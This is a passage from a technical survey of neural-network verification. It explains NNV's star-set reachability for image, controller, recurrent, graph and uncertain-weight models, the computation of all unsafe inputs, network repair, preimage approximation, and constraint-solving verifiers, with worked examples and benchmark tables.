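| Exact, 8 cores | 42 | 521.9 | 42 | 89.9 |
| Approximate | 29 | 0.64 | 32 | 0.65 |
| Relaxed, 25% of LPs skipped | 8 | 0.62 | 6 | 0.64 |
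| Relaxed, 50% skipped | 2 | 0.57 | 1 | 0.57 |
| Relaxed, 75% skipped | 1 | 0.38 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Relaxed, all skipped | 0 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.03 |

Skipping a quarter of the LPs saved at most 3 percent of the time, and most of the proofs no longer succeeded. Relaxation is therefore a poor choice for ACAS Xu. It was designed for image networks with far more neurons, where solving every LP can take too long.

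### Convolutional networks

An ImageStar is a star whose centre (the anchor image) and basis vectors (the generator images) are images. Flattening them into columns would give an ordinary star, but keeping them as images lets NNV use standard image-processing code.

A convolutional layer replaces each small window of pixels with a weighted sum plus a bias. NNV applies the convolution with its bias to the anchor image and without the bias to each generator. This is the same rule as Wc + b for the centre and WV for the basis matrix, so the result is exact. NNV also handles average pooling, fully connected layers and batch normalization exactly, because they are affine too.

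In the 4 × 4 example from Tran and colleagues, only one pixel varies, and its value is 4 + α, with α between −2 and 2. The generator image is 1 at that pixel and 0 elsewhere. A 2 × 2 filter that moves two pixels at a time turns the generator into a 2 × 2 image with one nonzero entry, so only one of the four output pixels depends on α.

Max pooling needs a split or an enclosure. The block with the varying pixel contains 4 + α, 3, 2 and 0. Its maximum is 4 + α when α is at least −1 and 3 otherwise, so exact mode splits the star at α = −1. Approximate mode adds a coefficient β for the maximum, with

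β ≥ 4 + α,  β ≥ 3,  β ≤ 6.

The upper limit is the same for every α, which makes the enclosure loose. The maximum can also be written as 3 + ReLU(1 + α), and the triangle for that ReLU has a fifth of the enclosure's area. Rewriting max pooling with ReLUs, as nnenum does, can therefore give a tighter approximation.

Finding the candidates for each maximum could require solving a very large number of LPs. Tran and colleagues estimate that, at 0.01 seconds per LP, computing the exact ranges of all pixels in a 224 × 224 image with 32 channels would take about ten hours. NNV therefore starts with ranges that are quick to compute and solves LPs only where several candidates remain.

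The best-known ImageStar experiments use VGG16 and VGG19, image classifiers with more than 100 million parameters. Tran and colleagues took a picture of a bell pepper and a slightly altered copy that a network misclassifies. They then checked images along the line between the two:

original + (l + δ) × (altered − original),  0 ≤ δ ≤ δₘₐₓ.

Here l is the fraction of the alteration applied. The table shows some of the runs.

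| Network | l | δₘₐₓ | Exact mode | Approximate mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 50% | 10⁻⁷ | Robust, 65 s | Robust, 60 s |
| VGG19 | 50% | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Robust, 1,770 s | Robust, 197 s |
| VGG19 | 80% | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Robust, 175 s | Robust, 201 s |
| VGG19 | 98% | 10⁻⁷ | Not robust, 68 s | Unknown, 64 s |

In the last run, exact mode found an image that VGG19 classifies as a strawberry. Approximate mode could not establish whether the network can actually produce the unsafe outputs it computed.

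These input sets are extremely small. Each is a line segment described by one varying coefficient, although the images have about 150,000 values. Within a set, no value can change by more than about 0.00005 on a scale of 0 to 255. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that all the methods they know, including their own, handle large networks only when the input set is small.

They tested larger sets on three MNIST networks by darkening the brightest pixels. On the medium network at the hardest setting, they proved 88 of 100 cases with approximate ImageStars, 38 with their own version of the DeepPoly enclosure, and none with their own version of the zonotope method. The zonotope method took 93 seconds on one image, compared with 0.74 seconds for the ImageStar. Computing ranges with zonotopes requires no LPs, so at least part of that gap probably comes from the implementation.

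### Controllers in a loop

A neural network controller reads the state of a physical system, called the plant, and chooses an action that changes the next state. Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, showed how to analyse such a loop exactly when the plant is linear and moves in discrete steps:

xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ.

Exact propagation through the controller gives several control stars. Each uses the same coefficients as the state star, with extra constraints that select the states leading to it. If the state is c + Vα and the control is c′ + V′α, the next state is

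(Ac + Bc′) + (AV + BV′)α,

with the control star's constraints. The set is exact because every state stays paired with the action the controller takes there.

For example, let the next state be x + u, where u = −ReLU(x)/2 and x starts between −1 and 1. The next state is x/2 when x is positive and x when x is negative, so its true range is −1 to 0.5. A method that treats x and u as independent gets −1.5 to 1. After a second step, the true range is −1 to 0.25, but that method gives −2 to 1.

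Tran and colleagues applied the method to a controller that brakes a car in front of a stationary obstacle. A second network converts the braking force and speed into an acceleration. Earlier polyhedron and interval methods did not preserve the relationship between force and speed, and their sets became too large to be useful after two steps.

In exact mode, the number of stars grows over time because the controller can split every star at every step. Approximate mode avoids this growth by enclosing all the stars in a single box after each step. For 50 steps, exact mode took 831 seconds and approximate mode took 104. The approximate sets had almost no error for the first 45 steps and a small error in the last five.

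The researchers also searched for the highest starting speed they could prove safe. It was 4 metres per second when the obstacle was 10 to 20 metres away, and 26 metres per second when it was 90 to 100 metres away. By their formula, a car braking fully from 4 metres per second stops in less than a metre. The proofs cover a linear model of the car, which the researchers fitted to a driving simulator.

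For a nonlinear plant, NNV uses CORA, a toolbox that encloses the plant's motion in zonotopes. The controller step can remain exact, but the result for the whole loop is an over-approximation. Tran and colleagues tested four cruise controllers on ten ranges of starting positions. They proved that a controller with 100 neurons was safe in all ten ranges, but could prove this for one with 200 neurons in only five. They found no violations in random simulations of the other five, so the larger controller may be safe there too.

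Small changes to the plant can also affect whether a controller is safe. In *NNV*, the 2020 toolbox paper, a cruise controller trained on a linear model was safe in that model when the car ahead was fast enough. After the researchers added a small friction term, NNV found safety violations in every case they tested.

### Recurrent, segmentation and neural-ODE models

NNV 2.0 added three kinds of model. A recurrent network reads a sequence and carries a hidden state from one step to the next, for instance

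hₜ = ReLU(Whₜ₋₁ + Uxₜ + b).

At each step of a recurrent network, the sum inside the ReLU combines a star for the previous hidden state with a star for the new input. If the inputs at different steps vary independently, this combination is exact, and only the ReLU requires splitting the star or using a triangle relaxation. The combined star has the coefficients of both, so the number of coefficients grows with the length of the sequence.

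Manzanas Lopez and colleagues used approximate stars to test three small speaker-recognition networks on sequences of 5 to 20 steps, letting each input vary by 0.01. NNV proved robustness in 19 of 20 cases for two of the networks and in 18 for the third.

A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, so NNV has to check each pixel separately. These networks often shrink an image and then enlarge it. The transposed convolutions that enlarge it are affine, so NNV can analyze them exactly. The networks have so many ReLUs that NNV usually needs approximate or relaxed stars to handle them. On one image with 150 altered pixels, NNV showed that one network kept the correct class for 98.1 percent of the pixels and another for 97.2 percent. The first analysis took 7 seconds and the second took 55.

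A neural ODE replaces some layers with a differential equation. The equation's starting state is the input to this part of the network, and its state at a later time is the output. If the equation is linear, the output is an affine function of the input, so a star can represent it exactly. Nonlinear equations require an over-approximation, as nonlinear plants do. NNV proved two neural-ODE digit classifiers robust on all five images tested. The average time was 16 seconds for the smaller network and 120 seconds for the larger one.

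### Videos, graphs and uncertain weights

In September 2026, Tumlin and colleagues presented NNV3. Its new sets are all stars, but they differ in what the anchor and generators represent.

A VolumeStar represents a set of videos or three-dimensional scans. Three-dimensional convolutions and average pooling remain exact because they are affine, but ReLUs and max pooling do not. In a test on four-frame videos of digits, NNV3 proved 7 of 10 cases at each of three perturbation sizes and left the other 3 unknown. More frames or larger images require more generators, which increases memory use and running time.

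A GraphStar represents data attached to a graph. In a power grid, for example, the nodes are buses with voltages and power injections, and the edges are transmission lines with electrical properties. A graph neural network repeatedly updates each node by combining data from its neighbours. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (Tumlin, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) verifies two architectures in which this combination is linear. NNV3 uses triangles to enclose the ReLUs that follow.

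When edge data are uncertain, the method appears to have a second source of over-approximation besides the ReLU, the only one identified in the paper. The network uses the same edge data in every layer, but the method adds a new set of edge coefficients for each layer, so an uncertain line can have one value in the first layer and another in the second. The resulting set is still sound but larger than necessary. Reusing the same coefficients, as the closed-loop method does, would avoid this error.

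The paper's description of the input set raises a more serious question. It allows each node value to vary by up to ε but describes only one generator for each kind of value, shared by all nodes. With two uncertain values on each of 24 buses, that gives two generators instead of 48, so each kind of value can only change at all the buses together. If the program builds its sets this way, its proofs do not cover independent errors at different buses. This would also affect the paper's claim of tighter guarantees than CORA, unless CORA received the same sets.

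A ModelStar represents uncertain weights, which can result from rounding the weights to save memory. For a fixed input x, the product Wx is affine in the weights, so the set after one uncertain layer is exact. If the input also varies, Wx contains products of coefficients, so a star can only enclose the result. The same happens when several layers have uncertain weights.

Tumlin and colleagues tested weight errors equivalent to 8-bit rounding in one layer of an MNIST network. NNV3 proved that the classification stayed correct for 69 of 100 images, while an earlier method proved this for 13. ModelStar covers errors in the stored weights but not the rounding that low-precision hardware performs during the calculation.

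### Fairness checks

FairNNV, another part of NNV3, uses ordinary stars to check two kinds of fairness. Counterfactual fairness requires the prediction to stay the same when only a sensitive attribute changes. Individual fairness also lets the other inputs vary slightly. The score is the percentage of tested people for whom NNV3 can prove the property.

On census data, a network with hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons scored 89 percent for counterfactual fairness, and one with 50 hidden neurons scored 87 percent. When the other inputs could vary by up to 0.1, the scores fell to 22 and 27 percent. The time per person rose from under a second to 5.5 seconds for the smaller network and 99 seconds for the larger one.

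If the sensitive attribute has only a few possible values, running the network on each is enough to check counterfactual fairness. Sets become useful when other inputs vary over a continuous range.

### The probabilistic mode

Some networks are too large even for approximate stars. For these, NNV3 offers a mode based on conformal inference, a statistical method that uses sampled data to bound future errors. It works as follows:

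1. Draw inputs at random from the input set and train a simpler model to imitate the network.
2. Draw a second sample, called the calibration set, and measure the simpler model's error on each input.
3. Sort the errors and choose one near the top as a limit.
4. Enlarge the simpler model's output set by that limit.

*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) also describes a more basic version that uses conformal inference alone and produces a box.

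The guarantee is that, with at least 99.9 percent confidence, the calibration set yields a reachable set that has at least a 99.9 percent chance of containing the output for a new random input.

Suppose the limit is the largest error among m calibration inputs. It is too low only if the sample misses the worst 0.1 percent of inputs entirely, which has probability 0.999ᵐ. At 6,905 samples this probability falls below 0.001, so confidence in the limit exceeds 99.9 percent. NNV3 used 9,230 samples, the minimum for the same confidence when the second-largest error sets the limit.

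This guarantee is weaker than soundness because it allows up to one output in 1,000 to fall outside the set. Suppose a specification for the example network forbids y ≥ 0.9999. The input (1, 0) gives y = 1, so the property is false, but only about one random input in 40,000 violates it. If we draw 9,230 inputs and use the second-largest output as the upper limit, the resulting interval misses every violation in about 98 percent of runs. The check would then report that the property holds, even though the statistical guarantee can still be correct. The guarantee also applies only to inputs drawn from the sampling distribution, and an attacker can choose inputs differently.

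The advantage is that the running time depends mainly on how long the network takes to run, not on how many neurons are unstable. Tumlin and colleagues tested three of the 72 competition properties for TinyYOLO, a network that detects objects in images. NNV3 reported that all three held, in 111 to 132 seconds each. Tumlin and colleagues state that any analysis with a probabilistic step gives only a probabilistic result.

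### NNV3's comparison under a time limit

Tumlin and colleagues compared NNV3 with the AI Verification Library, a commercial product from MathWorks, the maker of MATLAB. Each run had a 900-second limit. The first two benchmarks are ACAS Xu properties, and the third uses networks trained by reinforcement learning. The relaxed mode skipped half of the LPs.

| Benchmark | Method | Proved | Refuted | Unknown | Timed out | Mean time (s) |
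|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property 3 (20 instances) | NNV3 exact | 8 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 58.23 |
| | NNV3 approximate | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0.69 |
| | NNV3 relaxed | 1 | 2 | 17 | 0 | 0.30 |
| | MathWorks | 0 | 3 | 17 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Property 4 (20 instances) | NNV3 exact | 9 | 3 | 0 | 8 | 83.99 |
| | NNV3 approximate | 9 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0.90 |
| | NNV3 relaxed | 1 | 2 | 17 | 0 | 0.30 |
| | MathWorks | 0 | 1 | 19 | 0 | 0.07 |
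| Reinforcement learning (50 instances) | NNV3 exact | 32 | 15 | 1 | 2 | 5.36 |
| | NNV3 approximate | 32 | 14 | 4 | 0 | 0.14 |
| | NNV3 relaxed | 32 | 14 | 4 | 0 | 0.08 |
| | MathWorks | 20 | 11 | 19 | 0 | 0.04 |

On property 3, approximate mode proved two more instances than exact mode. This could happen only because of the time limit, since exact mode would eventually decide every instance. Exact mode must finish all the pieces before it can prove anything, while approximate mode has only one star to process. That star is sufficient if the outputs stay far enough from the unsafe set, even when the network has thousands of pieces. The two modes may also have proved different instances, so running both could prove more than either does alone.

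The mean times for exact mode evidently exclude timeouts, since nine runs of 900 seconds alone would raise the average for property 3 to at least 405 seconds. Counting every timeout as 900 seconds gives means of about 437 seconds for property 3 and 410 seconds for property 4.

The number of timeouts is surprising because in 2020, NNV's exact mode finished property 3 on all 45 networks in 1,371 seconds on four cores, or about 30 seconds per network. The 2026 tests used a newer processor with 24 cores. A different LP solver or less parallel processing might explain the slowdown, so the table is weak evidence about what exact star sets can achieve. The one "unknown" from exact mode is also odd for a complete method.

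The MathWorks library's results depend on the type of property. It offered only interval bounds for these specifications, but it has a more precise method for checking whether an image classifier keeps the same label. On an MNIST network with residual connections, which let data skip layers, both tools proved all 25 cases at every perturbation size. The MathWorks library always took about 10 seconds, while NNV3's time rose from 6 to 35 seconds as the perturbation grew.

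### Competition use, n2v and attention

In competition, NNV combines its modes. Ladner and colleagues describe the usual order for 2026:

1. Run the network on a fixed number of sampled inputs to look for a violation.
2. If there is none, try a relaxed star.
3. If that fails, try the more precise approximate star.
4. Where possible, run exact analysis until it reaches a result or the time runs out.

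The team changes the starting point for some benchmarks, depending on their size. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe the same sequence for the previous year. In both years, NNV could also use the probabilistic mode for large networks, so a "holds" result from NNV in the competition is not always a proof.

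The same university also entered n2v, a Python successor to NNV that works directly with the machine-learning library PyTorch. n2v is fully open source, while NNV requires a MATLAB licence. It supports exact and approximate stars, zonotopes, boxes and the probabilistic mode, solves LPs in batches, and searches for violations by following the network's gradients. In its first competition, n2v placed eighth and NNV placed fifth.

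NNV3 does not yet support attention, the operation in transformers that sets how much each part of the input influences the others. Tumlin and colleagues list this as a limitation and have started work on it. However, the documentation site lists vision transformers as supported, and NNV entered the 2026 competition's vision-transformer benchmark. It may have relied on sampling or the probabilistic mode, since both only require running the network.

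Attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, and it usually applies softmax, a curved function, to the results. Neither operation is piecewise linear, so stars generally cannot represent the output exactly, just as they generally cannot for tanh. Supporting transformers would therefore extend NNV's approximate analysis but not its exact mode.

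## Computing every input that leads to an unsafe output

When a property fails, most verifiers report one input that violates it. Exact star propagation can return every violating input, as a list of polytopes in the input space. This takes little extra computation, because every output star still has the coefficients of the input star.

### From unsafe outputs back to inputs

Let the input star consist of the points c + Vα with Cα ≤ d. At the end of path i, the output star consists of the points cᵢ + Vᵢα with Cᵢα ≤ dᵢ, a list that contains the original constraints and the cuts made along the path. Let the unsafe set U be the outputs y with Hy ≤ f. The program does the following for each output star:

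1. Substitute cᵢ + Vᵢα for y, which turns the unsafe condition into HVᵢα ≤ f − Hcᵢ.
2. Add these inequalities to Cᵢα ≤ dᵢ and solve one LP to see whether any α satisfies them all. If none does, the path contains no unsafe input.
3. Otherwise, keep the combined constraints but replace cᵢ and Vᵢ with the input star's c and V.

The result is a star in the input space. The program never inverts a layer, so the computation works however much the network flattens the set.

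Tran and colleagues state as a theorem that the union of these stars is the complete set of unsafe inputs. The proof uses the fact that, on each path, F(c + Vα) = cᵢ + Vᵢα for every α satisfying Cᵢα ≤ dᵢ. This is true at the start, and each step preserves it. An affine layer applies the same map to the point and to the star. A neuron that is on changes neither, and a neuron that is off sets the same coordinate to zero in both.

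Any unsafe input x lies in the input set, so x = c + Vα for some α with Cα ≤ d. At every split, α satisfies the constraint of at least one half, so it ends up in some output star i. In that star, F(x) = cᵢ + Vᵢα, and since F(x) is unsafe, α also satisfies HVᵢα ≤ f − Hcᵢ. Hence x belongs to the star that the program built for path i. The union of these stars contains no safe inputs, because every point in them is an allowed input whose output lies in U.

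This proof uses the shared coefficients, which link each input to its output. The exact reachable set alone would not be enough, because it does not include that link.

The search can still use an approximation to close safe branches early. This loses part of the reachable set but no unsafe inputs, because a closed branch contains none. The only change is that the search must continue after the first violation.

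### The unsafe region of the example network

Suppose the specification for the example network forbids y ≥ 0.5. Of its seven output stars, the four on which the last neuron is off have y = 0 throughout and are safe. The other three reach the unsafe set:

| Neurons that are on | Unsafe condition | Corners of the unsafe inputs (a, b) | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 2a − 1 ≥ 0.5, so a ≥ 0.75 | (0.75, −0.75), (0.75, 0.75), (1, 1), (1, −1) | 0.4375 |
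| z1 and the last | a + b ≥ 1.5 | (0.5, 1), (0.75, 0.75), (1, 1) | 0.0625 |
| z2 and the last | a − b ≥ 1.5 | (0.5, −1), (0.75, −0.75), (1, −1) | 0.0625 |

Together, the unsafe inputs form a six-sided region with corners (0.5, 1), (1, 1), (1, −1), (0.5, −1), (0.75, −0.75) and (0.75, 0.75). Its area is 0.5625, about 14 percent of the input square's area of 4. The region is not convex, because (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1) are both unsafe but their midpoint (0.5, 0) gives y = 0, which is safe. The smallest convex set containing the region is a rectangle of area 1, and almost half of it is safe.

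The number of unsafe stars is a poor measure of how much of the input set is unsafe. Here three of the seven stars, or 43 percent, contain unsafe outputs, but much of the input region they cover is safe.

### One counterexample or all of them

Most tools don't need to find more than one violation. Ladner and colleagues describe a scoring system that gives 10 points for a single valid counterexample, so a tool that found every unsafe input would score no higher. Tran and colleagues note that random simulation is often enough to find a counterexample.

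The activation pattern of a single counterexample determines a whole polytope of unsafe inputs. In the example, the input (1, 0) leads to the trapezoid where a ≥ 0.75 and all three neurons are on, which makes up 78 percent of the unsafe region. This trapezoid does not show where the two unsafe triangles are. A solver could find them by excluding the known polytopes and searching again. It would need one search for each unsafe polytope and a final one to show that none are left.

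Tran and colleagues computed the complete set of unsafe inputs for ACAS Xu network 2-8. The network satisfies property 3, so they made up a stricter property for the same input box, which forbids a clear-of-conflict score of at least 15.8 together with a strong-right score of at most 15.09. Of the 421 output stars, 60 overlapped this unsafe set, and the program constructed the 60 corresponding input stars in 0.99 seconds. That time excludes computing the reachable set, which had taken 31 seconds on 90 cores, including the check of property 3.

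That one-second computation depends on the full enumeration before it. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) notes that finding all unsafe inputs exactly is #P-hard, whereas deciding whether one exists is NP-complete. Network 2-8 was easy because its input box was small.

### Repairing a network

Yang and colleagues used complete sets of unsafe inputs to retrain networks. Their method stores each piece's corners in a facet-vertex incidence matrix, so it can use the corners directly as training data. It repeats these steps:

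1. Compute the unsafe input pieces for every property. If there are none and the network is still accurate enough, stop.
2. Run the network on the corners of the pieces.
3. Move each unsafe output just across the nearest boundary of the unsafe set.
4. Add the corrected pairs to the training data, along with some safe ones, and retrain.

They tested the repair method on HorizontalCAS, a publicly available system related to ACAS Xu, with 45 networks of 300 ReLUs each. They trained all 45 to an accuracy above 94 percent and found that 11 violated at least one of three properties. The method repaired all 11. Nine took two or three rounds and less than a minute each, and the other two took 11 rounds (504 seconds) and 14 rounds (1,086 seconds). Accuracy fell by 0.31 percentage points in one network and rose by up to 2.25 points in the others. Some of that rise may come from the additional training.

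Yang and colleagues argue that corners are sufficient because the output that needs the largest correction always lies at one. This is true if a single inequality defines the unsafe set, but not in general. Suppose outputs from 0 to 1 are unsafe and one piece produces all of them. Both corners then lie on the boundary and need almost no correction, while the output that needs the most is 0.5, in the middle. The final guarantee doesn't depend on this argument, because the loop stops only after an exact analysis finds no unsafe inputs.

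The properties themselves have a bigger problem. According to the paper, HorizontalCAS issues the advisory with the highest score, while ACAS Xu issues the one with the lowest. Yet the property for an intruder straight ahead still requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score, as in ACAS Xu. A HorizontalCAS network can satisfy this property and still issue "clear of conflict", which is the dangerous advice here, as long as it doesn't rank that advice last. If the experiments used the properties as printed, the results show that the method can enforce a specification, but not that the repaired networks are safer in these encounters.

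The second test was a simulated rocket landing on a barge. The controller has nine inputs and 100 ReLUs, and its outputs pass through tanh. Yang and colleagues analysed the network without tanh, which exact sets cannot represent. This did not affect the two properties, because they depend only on the signs of the outputs, which tanh preserves. They had no correct outputs to train on, so they started practice landings from the unsafe corners and penalized unsafe actions.

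All 15 attempts to repair unsafe controllers, five for each of three controllers, succeeded within two to six rounds. The average reward rose in 11 attempts and fell in four, by 16.5 percent in the worst case. Fixing a violation of one safety property sometimes caused a violation of the other, probably because the two properties' input regions lie close together. Checking every property in each round catches such failures. The quick filter that discards safe pieces early sped up the rocket analysis but made no clear difference for HorizontalCAS.

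### Safe operating regions

Every input in the set that lies outside the unsafe pieces is safe. Running the network is enough to classify a single known input, so the pieces are more useful for planning ahead. They can be used to measure how far an operating point is from the nearest unsafe input, and to check whether a simple limit on the inputs would exclude every unsafe one.

In the example, every input with a < 0.5 is safe. Restricting the network to these inputs keeps an area of 3 out of the total safe area of 3.4375, so this simple rule excludes about 13 percent of the safe inputs. Such a rule is harder to see with 60 polytopes in five dimensions. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* argues for compact descriptions of unsafe regions because they are easier to interpret and help in designing a safe fallback.

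### How much of the input set fails

The unsafe pieces overlap only on their boundaries, so the unsafe volume is the sum of their volumes. If every input varies, the input star's basis matrix V is square and invertible, so the determinant formula for a star's volume applies to every piece, even when the network maps that piece to a lower-dimensional output set.

Computing the exact volume of the coefficient polytope is the hard part. It is feasible with five inputs but generally infeasible with hundreds.

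Random sampling can estimate the unsafe share of inputs without computing any sets. With 10,000 random inputs to the example network, the estimate would usually be within 0.7 percentage points of the true 14 percent. But a sample can easily miss a very small unsafe region. Once the exact pieces are known, a program could put a small box around each one and sample only inside the boxes.

Yang and colleagues used sampling to track the share of inputs that were unsafe during the HorizontalCAS repairs. They did not do this for the rocket, saying that sampling works poorly in high dimensions. The accuracy of such an estimate depends on the size of the share and not directly on the dimension, so the likelier reason is that the unsafe regions occupied a tiny part of the nine-dimensional input box.

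A specification can also require that at least a proportion p of the input volume produces allowed outputs, which *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls a quantitative property. The example network satisfies this for p = 0.85 but not for p = 0.9, since about 85.9 percent of its inputs give y below 0.5.

### Computing the set backwards

The preimage of the unsafe set U is the set of all inputs that the network maps into U. A program can compute it by starting from U and working back through the layers, instead of propagating the input set forwards. Forets and Schilling (2023) give an exact algorithm for this in *The inverse problem for neural networks*. They trace the idea to older work by Maire, whose method did not cover the ReLU.

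An affine layer is easy to handle in this direction. If the outputs must satisfy Cy ≤ d, then substituting Wx + b for y gives

CWx ≤ d − Cb,

with the same number of inequalities, even if W has no inverse. Halfspace descriptions, which were so awkward for forward propagation, work well here. For a ReLU layer, the algorithm goes through all on/off combinations. It replaces the output of each neuron that is off with 0 and requires its input to be at most 0. Where a neuron is on, output and input are equal and must be positive.

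In the example, y ≥ 0.5 requires the last neuron to be on, with z1 + z2 ≥ 1.5. The layer before it has four combinations:

- With both neurons on, u + v ≥ 1.5, which means a ≥ 0.75.
- With only z1 on, u ≥ 1.5, which means a + b ≥ 1.5.
- With only z2 on, v ≥ 1.5, which means a − b ≥ 1.5.
- With both off, the condition becomes 0 ≥ 1.5, which is impossible.

Intersecting these with the on/off conditions and the input square gives the same three pieces as before. The backward computation does not need to process the four safe stars.

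The algorithm's weakness is that it builds pieces without first determining which activation patterns the input set can produce. If the input square were limited to a ≤ 0.4, it would build the same three pieces, and only the final step would show that they are empty. Like the early polyhedron method, it goes through every on/off combination of a layer's neurons, while star propagation splits only at unstable neurons. Forets and Schilling report that in networks with many neurons per layer, most of the pieces were empty. The survey *When to Trust AI* (2023) gives an example with two neurons per layer in which one target set becomes four polytopes after one ReLU layer and 16 after the next.

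The backward method has an advantage when the relevant input range is unknown, because a forward analysis needs an input range to start from. Forets and Schilling trained a small network to compute x²/20 on inputs from −20 to 20, then asked which inputs give outputs between 100 and 105. The correct answer is the two intervals from 44.72 to 45.83 and from −45.83 to −44.72. The network's preimage was 68.46 to 71.48 and −80.88 to −77.35, so outside the training range the network's output grows too slowly and is not symmetric like the parabola.

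They also proved that no input makes the network output a negative number. In this case, the result already follows from the last layer, since its weights and bias are all positive.

### Inner and outer approximations

Exact preimages soon have too many pieces, so most recent work approximates them. An inner approximation contains only inputs whose outputs lie in U. An outer approximation contains every such input and possibly others. Guaranteeing that an operating region is safe requires an outer approximation of the unsafe inputs or an inner approximation of the safe ones.

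Linear bounds on the network can give both a subset and a superset of the unsafe inputs. Suppose the network's output F(x) satisfies L(x) ≤ F(x) ≤ M(x) on the input set, where L and M are affine, and outputs of at least 0.5 are unsafe. Then every input with L(x) ≥ 0.5 is unsafe, and every unsafe input satisfies M(x) ≥ 0.5.

For the example network, replacing each ReLU with the lower bound ReLU(x) ≥ x gives y ≥ 2a − 1, so all inputs with a ≥ 0.75 are unsafe. This strip has an area of 0.5, so one polytope covers 89 percent of the unsafe region without any splitting. The upper sides of the triangles give y ≤ 2(a + 2)/3, which is above 0.5 everywhere on the square, so the outer approximation excludes no inputs. After splits at both hidden neurons, the inner approximation is exact, but the outer one still has an area of 1.25, more than twice the unsafe region's true area of 0.5625.

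PREMAP, Zhang and colleagues' tool, repeatedly splits the part of the input set where the approximation is worst. It can stop at any time with a valid result. An earlier version of this work, *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023), compared inner approximations with exact preimages on nine aircraft networks, each with 21 hidden neurons and three inputs free to vary. The exact preimages had 131 polytopes on average, and the approximations had 12. Computing the approximation took less than 20 seconds per network and was on average 564 times faster than the exact computation, which was slow even for networks this small.

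Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues extended the tool to convolutional networks in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) and made it at least ten times faster on control tasks. In tests on image classifiers, where a patch of 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels in the image could take any colours, the new version finished about three times as many of the harder cases within ten minutes.

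The polytopes in these approximations are proven correct, but the program estimates their volumes from random samples. A statement like "at least 90 percent of inputs are safe" is therefore statistical unless someone also computes the volumes exactly. Björklund and colleagues added confidence intervals, which were less than one percent wide in most cases with 2,000 samples.

Approximate regions can also replace exact ones in training. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) trains networks to certify that a controlled system stays safe, and includes an approximate enumeration of the unsafe regions in the training loop. A standard gradient attack would supply only individual violations.

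### Shrinking the input set during verification

Koller and colleagues use an outer approximation of the unsafe inputs to speed up ordinary verification. Their method, part of the CORA toolbox, encloses the network's outputs in a zonotope. Some of the zonotope's coefficients, α, come from the input set, and others, β, represent the error at each approximated neuron. An output has the form c′ + Gα + Eβ, so the unsafe condition Hy ≤ f becomes

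HGα ≤ f − Hc′ − HEβ.

The errors β are unknown, but each lies between −1 and 1. Choosing them as favourably as possible for a violation gives

HGα ≤ f − Hc′ + |HE|𝟏,

where |HE|𝟏 adds up the absolute values in each row. Inputs that fail this condition are certainly safe, and the program can discard them. The remaining input set is smaller, which narrows the neurons' ranges and makes the next enclosure tighter, so the program repeats the process.

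This can be enough to prove the example network safe without any splitting. Suppose outputs of at least 1.2 are unsafe. With the thinnest band around each ReLU, the zonotope gives y ≤ a/2 + 1.5, so an unsafe input must have a ≥ −0.6. Repeating the calculation on this smaller set raises the lower bound on a to −0.17, then to 0.28, 0.69 and 0.96. The sixth pass requires a ≥ 1.08, which no input in the square satisfies, so the network is safe. If outputs of at least 0.5 are unsafe, however, the first pass discards nothing and the program has to split.

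On ACAS Xu, the refinement reduced the average number of subproblems from 1,611 to 652. The tool solved 99.5 percent of the instances with or without it, but the longest running time fell from 32.5 to 15.1 seconds, even though the slowest single iteration took more than twice as long. On a benchmark of sentence classifiers, the refinement reduced the number of subproblems by 65 percent and raised the share of solved instances from 80.8 to 89.2 percent.

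## Set propagation compared with constraint solving

Constraint solving treats verification as a search for one violating input. A solver encodes the input set, the network and the unsafe set as a single system of constraints, then either finds a point that satisfies all of them or shows that none exists. Urban and Miné found that most formal methods for trained networks use SMT, optimization or abstract interpretation. The first two are forms of constraint solving, and the third is the theory behind over-approximation.

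### Three ways to search for a violation

Suppose the specification for the example network forbids y ≥ 1.2. The largest output is 1, so the property holds, and a solver has to prove that the constraints have no solution.

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver combines a SAT solver, which sets neurons on or off one at a time, with an LP solver, which checks whether any input satisfies the resulting inequalities. If none does, the SMT solver finds which choices conflict and adds a rule so that it never tries that combination again. In the example, one such rule is that the last neuron cannot be on when z1 and z2 are both off, because it would receive −1. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer built the verifier NeuralSAT on this scheme, usually called DPLL(T). Katz and colleagues' Reluplex delays the choices by temporarily allowing a neuron's output to be inconsistent with its input. It tries to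 repair the mismatch inside the LP solver and splits the neuron only if repeated repairs fail.

A mixed-integer program (MIP) is an LP in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a neuron with input x between l and u and output y, the program adds a variable δ that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off, with

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ x,  y ≤ uδ,  y ≤ x − l(1 − δ).

The second and fourth inequalities give y = x when δ = 1, and the first and third give y = 0 when δ = 0. A MIP solver starts by letting every δ take fractional values, which turns the problem into an ordinary LP. For a single neuron, the feasible pairs (x, y) then form exactly the triangle from the earlier relaxation. In the example, this LP gives y ≤ 2, which is not enough, so the solver fixes one δ at 0 and then at 1, and continues until every branch has a bound below 1.2.

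In neural network verification, "branch and bound" usually means a tool that replaces most LPs with bounds that are faster to compute, although MIP solvers also use branch and bound. The tool bounds the network's outputs over a set of inputs, discards the set if the bounds exclude all unsafe outputs, and otherwise splits a neuron or the input box. α-β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, bounds each neuron above and below by linear functions and substitutes these backwards through the layers. An unstable neuron has a valid lower bound y ≥ λx for every slope λ between 0 and 1, and the program searches for the slopes that give the tightest result by gradient steps.

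### The same linear problem at every leaf

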